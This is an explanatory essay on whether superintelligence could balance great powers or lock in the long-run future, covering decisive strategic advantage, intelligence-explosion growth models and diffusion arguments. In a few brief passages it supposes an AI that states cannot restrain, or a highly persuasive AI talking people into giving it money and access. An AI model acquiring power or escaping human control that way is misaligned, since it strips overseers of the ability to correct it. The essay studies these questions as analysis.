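# Whether superintelligence could balance great powers or decide the long-run future

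## What would it mean to balance great powers or decide the future?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on strategy make two claims about its political effects. One is that a superintelligence could balance the great powers, offsetting their strengths and keeping any of them from dominating the rest. The other is that whoever controlled it would decide the long-run future of humanity. These claims are in tension, because a system strong enough to restrain the United States and China at once would probably be strong enough to rule them. Both use terms from international relations and the philosophy of AI, and much of the disagreement comes from people using those terms to mean different things.

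### Power between states

A great power is a state strong enough that other states everywhere must take it into account. A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can impose its will on all the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the usual explanation for why states care about this balance, which is that no authority stands above them and help from others is uncertain, so each watches its strength relative to its rivals. States that see another pulling ahead can arm themselves or find allies. Before 1914 Britain did both against Germany, building battleships and settling its colonial disputes with France and Russia. Both responses take years, so a state whose strength grew faster than others could arm or negotiate could not be balanced this way.

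Nuclear weapons let a weaker state hold off a stronger one without matching its strength, because they can give it a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a surprise attack. Submarines provide much of this ability because an attacker cannot find them all. In the newsletter essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale lists three conditions for a second strike: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons must survive, and the retaliation must do harm the attacker cares about. An attacker could undermine any of these conditions, for instance by killing the leadership, destroying every missile and submarine, or protecting its own population with shelters and missile defences.

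### Machines and leads

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, though writers differ on how much more. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which established much of this vocabulary, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also records a stricter definition, under which a system must surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. Most arguments about power need only the weaker definition.

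American officials have begun to use the word for something much broader. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the order, explains that for now the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal statute, so quite modest software can qualify. An official statement about "Super Intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with machines that outthink people.

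Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. This is a demanding standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be harder than threatening destruction. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough either, because the United States outclassed its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still, in his judgement, failed to get the political results it wanted. Those wars are imperfect evidence, since the United States held back much of its force, but they do show that the losses a state will accept and the harm it will inflict limit what it can do with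 superior weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of advantage by whether rivals keep a working nuclear deterrent. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries in most contests, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's infrastructure, but would leave their nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly", the only one of the two that would be a decisive strategic advantage, would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will.

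The United States came close to a decisive advantage from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when, according to Pimpale, it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers urged a preventive attack, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Pimpale therefore includes "plausible political will" in his definition of a decisive advantage, whereas Bostrom separated the ability from the willingness to use it. It is also unclear whether the United States had the ability. The Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and the first small stock of atomic bombs might not have defeated it.

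Complete domination would produce a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain such as taxation and territory. Under his definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Lock-in means that some values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. A singleton would make lock-in easier but is not itself lock-in, since a world republic could keep changing its laws and values.

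### A counterweight to whom, and how?

A counterweight, in the most familiar sense, is something a state owns. A country short of soldiers or factories might use AI to offset a rival's larger army or economy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that wealth and population have long underpinned influence, but capable AI agents turn capital into labour, so power may come to depend on how many advanced chips a state has and how good the systems running on them are. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea looking for such an edge in chips, energy, data centres or talent. But the two leading powers they would need to offset already have most of the computing capacity. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the hardware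 that trains and runs AI models, and China had 15 percent.

Another idea is that the superintelligence could itself act as a party between states, belonging to none of them. Bostrom sketched something close to this in 2005. He described a machine that people would hardly notice, which would enforce a few background conditions such as security and leave the rest alone. By his own definition, though, that machine is a singleton. If no state can threaten or thwart a system, it has ended the balance of power, even if it behaves gently. To be a counterweight in the strict sense, it would have to be strong enough to shift the balance between states but weak enough for states together to overrule it. It is doubtful that anything far more capable than people would stay within those limits.

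A deadlock in which rivals block each other can also balance great powers, even if nobody builds a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state considering a bid for sole dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly by degrading the training of its models or openly by striking its data centres, so it would not dare to try. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. Mateusz describes a less comfortable deadlock, in which both sides race and acquire formidable military AI, but neither gains a decisive advantage or risks striking first. He expects that to look like the Cold War, including proxy wars.

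### Leading for decades, or deciding for good

Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 decided a great deal, including who policed the sea lanes and how international institutions worked, but neither decided these things permanently. Someone who says that the winner in AI will decide the future may mean a similar lead, one that lasts some decades and that later generations or rising states can undo.

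The stronger meaning is that the winner could fix values or institutions indefinitely. To do this, it must also keep foreign rivals, its own subjects and its own successors from reversing the result. Bostrom identified outside corrections that would have to disappear. In a world of many states, a badly run country falls behind, its people leave, foreign ideas seep in or neighbours intervene. A singleton that went bad would face none of these corrections. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, adds that a dictator whose robotic army and police obeyed perfectly would have no coups or popular uprisings to fear.

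Writers easily slip from one meaning to the other. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, hoping that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, an "eternal 1991". Only the word "eternal" makes this the stronger claim. Evidence that AI could restore the predominance the United States had in 1991 would not show that the predominance would last.

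### How the claims developed

The earliest version of the idea did not involve rival states. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had served in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at such activities could design better machines still. The result would be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (excerpted on Bookmate).

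Pimpale traces the idea from Good through the novelist Vernor Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. Yudkowsky made power over others part of the idea when he coined the term "pivotal act" for the use of one well-behaved AI to halt all competing projects. Bostrom generalised this in his singleton note, written in 2005 and published in 2006, arguing that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. He thought an eventual singleton more likely than not, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend is weak support, because the number of sovereign states has risen a great deal since 1945.

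Bostrom's 2014 book gave the lead its name, and Paul Christiano raised an objection within months, in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would account for only a modest fraction of world output even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast and surprising changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, but without them he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

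Aschenbrenner recast the argument as a contest pitting the United States and its allies against China. According to Mateusz, Aschenbrenner's essays and one by Amodei did most to spread the case for racing in 2024. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In a 2025 response, Hendrycks and colleagues agreed that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be overwhelmingly powerful, and concluded that its rivals would therefore have every reason to stop it from developing it first.

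### Two views of the technology

According to the transcendent view, superintelligence would be unlike any earlier technology and could override the usual limits on power. Aschenbrenner gives the fullest statement of this view. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, while robot factories raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much, and that after a fast intelligence explosion a lead of months might be enough. He expects such an advantage to defeat even nuclear deterrents, though he concedes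 that unknown frictions could slow everything down. The Iraqi comparison supports the claim that a technological gap can decide a battle between armies, but it provides no evidence about nuclear deterrence because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

On the ordinary-technology view, AI will change societies as electricity or the steam engine did, at the pace people and organisations adopt it. The nearest position in Amadori and colleagues' survey is the "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks, perhaps nearly all, without giving any one actor a weapon that prevails over everyone else. The view is therefore compatible with high expectations of AI, provided that other things remain scarce. Critics cited by Pimpale argue that a new weapon may need physical experiments and large amounts of power as well as intelligence, that armed forces must fit it into what they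 already have, and that secrets leak. If they are right, diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use across an economy or between countries, matters at least as much as invention. Segal reports that the middle powers are counting on this.

| | Transcendent view | Ordinary-technology view |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI research accelerates itself; months or a few years could separate human-level from far superhuman systems | Change takes years to decades, at the pace of adoption |
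| Conversion into power | New weapons and automated industry follow quickly and may defeat nuclear deterrence | Testing, building and training take time; nuclear deterrence holds |
| Catch-up | The leader's gap widens by itself until rivals cannot close it | Ideas leak and rivals copy; a good adopter can overtake an inventor |
| Permanence | The winner could make its position last indefinitely | A lead may last decades and then erode |

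Someone can combine different positions across the rows. They may expect AI research to race ahead and armies to absorb the results slowly, or expect overwhelming weapons but also expect rivals to intervene before anyone has them. The other rows still depend on speed, however. Pimpale thinks that systems descended from today's language models would take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, whereas theorists of the early 2010s imagined hours to weeks. At the slower pace, several projects could advance together, which makes a decisive lead for any one of them less likely.

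### The argument in late 2026

Governments argue about this because the two views imply different policies. A state that expects a single winner has reason to race, sabotage its rivals or seek a ban, while a state that expects slow diffusion does better to spend its money on adoption. The American president has publicly taken the first view. An executive order of June 2026 already referred to "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026). On 29 September, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. The same day, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that the new body would also include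 the vice president and the treasury secretary. The opposition takes the technology just as seriously but wants the reverse. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bills behind her demands, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are still in committee. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, they would halt work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running.

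## Could AI improve itself fast enough to make a small lead decisive?

Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of months might be decisive only makes sense if AI progress becomes much faster than it is now. At the present pace, a rival six months behind has somewhat worse systems. If many years of progress happened in those six months, the rival would face systems unlike any it had dealt with.

The main reason to expect such an acceleration is the feedback loop that Good described in 1965. A company builds an AI system that can do part of the work of AI research and runs many copies of it. The copies find better training methods, designs or data, which the company uses to build a system that is more capable or needs fewer chips. The new system then takes over the research and gets more done. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists some early steps, which he regards as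 minor examples of partial automation. AI systems have found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that machines able to design better machines might not set off an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or the research could run short of something that AI cannot supply. Progress will accelerate only if better AI speeds up research by more than these obstacles slow it down.

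### A model of the loop

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for technological progress in general. Leaving out a constant, it is

g = A^(−β) · R^λ

Here A is the capability of AI software, g is its growth rate, and R is research effort. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful cognitive work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is usually at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

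While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows with A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Putting A in place of R gives g = A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

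Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the two cases with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. In the model, capability would become infinite after eight months. No real process would reach infinity, but one could follow the curve for a while before something stopped it.

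### Are the returns to research high enough?

The ratio r is the number of times software doubles in capability each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate it before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown.

For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also reports Epoch's central estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (1.6) and solvers for a class of logic problems (3.5). A much cruder calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4, because the typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent.

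These figures measure efficiency, so they miss most of the gains from making AI able to do new things. They also miss gains from work done after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools. Forethought thinks that correcting for each omission might raise the estimate by up to a factor of two, which gives an r of about 1 to 4. It then cuts this to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and a loop that ran on software alone wouldn't have that growth. It concludes that an explosion on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely".

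That is a fair reading of the range, but the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and the estimate depends more on the adjustments than on the data. The adjustments are educated guesses, and each is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold. The best measurement is also of image recognition, whereas the systems most likely to automate research are language models. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r is at least as high for language models.

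Even with r below 1, full automation could cause a burst of progress. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that it would double roughly every month or two just after full automation. In the growth model, shortening the doubling time from six months to one takes six times the research effort if λ is 1, and 36 times if λ is one half. That increase may not be hard to reach, because the computing power that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected this number to grow to millions within a few years. But the first fully automated researchers might be very slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

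Suppose the first doubling after automation takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year, even as progress slows. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### What a six-month lead is worth

If two projects follow the same path and one is ahead, the ratio of their capabilities is 2 to the power of (lead ÷ doubling time). A six-month lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

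| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.12 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 4,096 |

The six-month row is closest to recent experience. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This means efficiency doubled about every nine months, a figure that leaves out later improvements to what models can do.

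The table assumes steady growth. If growth is speeding up or slowing down, the gap changes even though the lead in time stays the same. Take Forethought's imaginary researchers again, and suppose a rival starts six months after the leader. In the accelerating case, the leader has completed seven doublings by the seventh month, a factor of 128, and the rival has not finished its first. In the fizzling case, the leader is two doublings ahead when the rival starts, but by the twenty-fourth month both have completed four. Whether a lead becomes decisive therefore depends heavily on r. The gap widens by itself if r is above 1 and closes if r is below 1, even when the initial burst is dramatic.

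All of this assumes the two projects have equal computing power and learn nothing from each other. A rival with more chips could make up for a late start, and leaked or stolen models would shorten the lead.

The factor of 64 measures the amount of cognitive work per chip. Sixty-four times as many researchers will usually get more done, but they may still fail at a problem that none of them can solve. Ord argues that there is no agreed scale for intelligence itself on which ratios mean anything. He gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Both accurately describe the same progress, so "64 times as intelligent" has no clear meaning.

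### Better software, better chips, more chips

AI could improve hardware as well as software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes self-reinforcing cycles in software, in AI chip quality, and in the capacity to produce those chips at scale, citing *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

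The case described so far, a software explosion, needs no new factories and could happen inside one company's existing data centres. It could therefore be the fastest of the three and the hardest for outsiders to see.

In a chip-technology explosion, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them, and the new chips run more AI or run it faster. Ord uses a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. If AI could supply all the labour behind the regular doubling of computing speed, each doubling would make the automated engineers twice as fast and so halve the time to the next one. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and the whole series would take four years. Forethought cites very high past returns, with r estimated at about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips that run AI,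 though it warns that both estimates may be too high. But each round is slow because engineers have to build and test physical equipment. Ord thinks that a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to design, whereas a better training method takes months.

In a chip-production explosion, AI helps to build more factories, which make more chips, which run more AI, even if the designs don't improve. Cunningham and colleagues model a financial version, in which AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more computing power and data. This loop could relieve shortages that would stop the other two, but it would start slowly, and rivals could see the factories being built. A country a few months ahead in algorithms would gain most from a software explosion, while a chip-production explosion would favour whichever country had the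 industrial base, even if its algorithms were slightly behind.

### Ideas, experiments and data

Rendall and colleagues count the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among what are perhaps the two strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) briefly surveys the critics and places Thorstad among those who think the case for an explosion relies on poorly supported premises, either about accelerating growth or about what greater intelligence would achieve in practice.

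History gives some support to the doubt about growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. But the growth model already accounts for this with a positive β. Agriculture also differs from AI in that its research workforce did not double whenever its output did. To defeat the argument on these grounds, a critic has to show that β is larger than λ in AI research, or that something else will stop the extra researchers from being useful.

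The most plausible bottleneck is a shortage of computing power for experiments. AI researchers learn what works largely by training models, so if hardware stayed fixed, adding automated researchers would leave less computing power for each. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes an estimate in which computing power has an exponent of about two-thirds in producing research. If that leaves one-third for the researchers, doubling their number raises output by only about 26 percent. On these figures, the effective value of r falls to about a third of its original value, which puts it below 1.

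Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new algorithm trains the same model with half the computation, the same data centre can run twice as many experiments. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. And a huge automated workforce could plan each experiment more carefully, remove bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

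The strength of this reply depends on how much computing power the important experiments need. If the computing power needed per experiment falls in proportion as A rises, then researchers and experiments both grow with A, and the threefold reduction disappears. If the informative experiments always need most of the data centre, more efficient algorithms allow larger experiments but not more of them. Forethought accepts that its estimate should be lower in that case. It also concedes that past researchers may have been picking the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware made available, and fixed hardware would provide no new scales. The forum post proposes testing some of this directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. That would be much better evidence than more arguments about historical averages, because computing power and the number of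 researchers rose together in the past.

Data could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides, including the argument that most algorithmic progress consists of getting more out of the same data. The limit may vary by field. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, as in mathematics and programming. Where no such check exists, performance may level off. AI research is partly checkable, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the error, so AI could keep improving itself while making much less progress at diplomacy or military strategy.

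### How quickly the loop can turn

Training a leading model from scratch has usually taken months. Ord calls this delay the generation time and centres his analysis on it, because the usual equations treat improvement as continuous and so leave the delay out.

If each trip around the loop always takes three months, only four improvements can happen in a year, so capability at the end of the year is finite however much each system improves on the last. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot approach infinity by a fixed date as it does in the simple model with r above 1. That would require the trips to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and then even a constant gain per trip would be enough.

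Forethought thinks training runs could keep getting shorter. If algorithms became thirty times more efficient, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger system. Ord agrees that the time between AI generations could fall a long way but considers it highly unlikely that it could approach zero. Some improvement loops are very short, such as a system rewriting the software tools around itself, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of improvements.

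He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have stages. Progress would start at the human rate and accelerate as automation shortened the loop. Once the loop could get no shorter, progress would continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate, and it would finally level off at some ceiling. The ceiling might be the most that current chips, or neural networks in general, can do, and it could be well below the highest possible intelligence.

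This suggests measuring a lead in generations. A project six months ahead is two generations ahead if each generation takes three months, and about twenty-six ahead if each takes a week. It also means that small leads could matter even without infinite growth. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at that rate.

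### Is the loop already running?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to check directly whether AI progress meets their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that capabilities would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that the condition holds if one extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents came into use is 9 percent.

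The difference between 9 and 15 percent a point is larger than it looks, because the effect compounds. A gain of ten points would multiply research productivity by about 2.4 at the lower rate and by 4 at the higher one. By this estimate, AI is already speeding up its own development, but the process still depends on growing supplies of chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues say the figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

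The weak point is the data, because the 9 percent figure relies on reported gains in AI engineers' productivity, which are hard for outsiders to check. Most of the figures that would settle the question are internal to AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets between staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. Ord wants them to report their generation times too. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a company's AI is doing important research or writing a lot of routine code.

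The speed of AI progress doesn't reliably show whether AI's improvements to itself are compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the growing difficulty of the work. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be under way while cases are few. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

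Ord adds a more general warning that applies to both r and the 15 percent threshold. Whether growth will explode depends on how returns behave over the whole range of future capability, and a measurement covers only a small part of that range. A figure on one side of the threshold today could cross it later. Ord still counts such measurements as evidence, and they are probably the best available, but they are better evidence about the next year or two than about where the process ends.

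In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These are forecasts about a situation nobody has seen, so they should count for less than even rough measurements.

### From more capable AI to more power

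A leader with a 64-fold advantage in software does not have 64 times its rival's army or income. Pimpale's critics point to slow adoption and leaked secrets. The sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues add that procurement and production take time and that opponents could develop countermeasures. Ord's account of the limits of intelligence also applies to war, where even a perfect reasoner could lose if it started from a bad enough position, and would find some chaotic systems and some opponents impossible to predict.

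Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might become extremely good at making AI more efficient but improve much less at everything else, in which case explosive progress on a laboratory's own measures would have only modest effects outside the laboratory. This is a serious possibility but not a safe assumption, because a system that can do all of AI research would have to write software, plan long projects and interpret surprising results, and those abilities are useful in many other kinds of work.

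The leader may also have little time to use its advantage. If the rival follows the same path six months behind and both projects eventually reach the same ceiling, the gap that opened during the explosion closes about six months after the leader levels off. A temporary advantage could still be decisive if the leader used it to do something lasting, such as disabling the rival's project or building weapons and factories that the rival could not match afterwards. But the leader would have only months to do this, while construction, testing and training outside the data centre would still take as long as they normally do. Very capable AI might shorten those tasks too, though probably by less than it shortened the research.

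## How would AI shift power if it spreads like earlier industrial technologies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the best-known defence of the view that AI is an ordinary technology, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society as much as those did, over decades. If they are right, a state's position will depend mostly on how well its companies, ministries and armed forces use AI, and a six-month lead in the laboratory will matter little.

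### From the laboratory to everyday use

A new AI method does nothing for an economy until someone turns it into a product and other people change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat invention, application and adoption as separate processes that run at different speeds. In a conference talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divided adoption into early adoption and adaptation, and illustrated the stages with programming. The large language model is the invention, and a code editor that uses one is the application. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor. Adaptation comes later, when habits and organisations change around the technology, and his example is extreme personalisation of software.

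Something different slows each process. AI systems learn fastest where mistakes do no harm, as in a game, but a company developing self-driving cars needs experience on real roads and can't safely put many cars there until they drive well. Applications lag because a model that does well on tests may still make a poor product. GPT-4 scored high on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. In medicine this gap can be dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis-prediction tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals, which missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

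Adaptation is usually the slowest part. The first factory owners to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came when owners rebuilt their factories with a small motor at each machine, which also meant reorganising the work and hiring different people. This change took about forty years. Some institutions take longer still. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone involved knows the delay does harm.

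In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a technology's diffusion depends on how much people use it and for what, not just on whether they have access. They were answering critics, many of whom thought AI adoption was already the fastest in history because ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in about two months. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently only doubled that number. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

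The figure for thinking models is weaker evidence than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically instead of relying on users to pick one from a menu. Some barriers to adoption can disappear in one software update, while others, such as the layout of a factory or the law on medical liability, cannot. The argument for decades of delay depends on how many of the remaining barriers are of the second kind.

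### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a more intelligent system is not automatically more powerful. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have roughly the same brains as their ancestors ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions. An AI system should therefore be compared with people who have computers and AI of their own. Even a highly intelligent system can do little without money, machinery or permission to act.

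Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from this that there are few real tasks where human limits matter so much that AI can leave people far behind, as it has in chess. They made the risky prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, objected that there was no reason for evolution on the savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that training and tools determine how well people forecast, and that a skilled team already gets close to the best accuracy the available data allows.

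Some evidence now counts against the prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat experts at forecasting or persuasion. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. Matching experts doesn't refute the prediction, but it makes it less likely to hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response, argues that the prediction is failing for both forecasting and persuasion. Being wrong about forecasting would do limited damage to the wider argument, since a government with excellent forecasts still needs forces and money to act on them. Being wrong about persuasion would do more, because a system that can talk people into giving it money and access can acquire power that it did not start with.

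Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI capabilities will stop improving. They complained when readers found their essay convincing because GPT-5 had disappointed them, and they say a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against it either. This is consistent, but it means benchmark scores can hardly test their view. The evidence has to come from what happens after capabilities arrive, in past technological revolutions or in the use of AI so far.

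### Who gained from earlier technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom Narayanan and Kapoor count among their influences, applied the same distinction to great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues against leading-sector theory, a common explanation of why great powers rise, which holds that a state gets ahead by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. The state invents first, collects monopoly profits while others catch up, and turns those profits into military and political strength. In this theory, the decisive period comes early and the gains are concentrated in the new industries.

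Ding thinks general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, matter more. They keep improving and become useful in almost every industry, and their largest effects arrive decades after the invention, across the whole economy. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) summarises the point that no single country can monopolise such a technology, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads it most widely. Ding attributes success at this to "skill infrastructure", the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers, which a country can lack even if it has the best scientists in the world.

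| Period | Leading industries | Technology that spread | State that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Cotton textiles, iron | Mechanised production | Britain |
| Second industrial revolution | Chemicals, electrical equipment | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
| Third industrial revolution | Consumer electronics, memory chips | Computers | United States |

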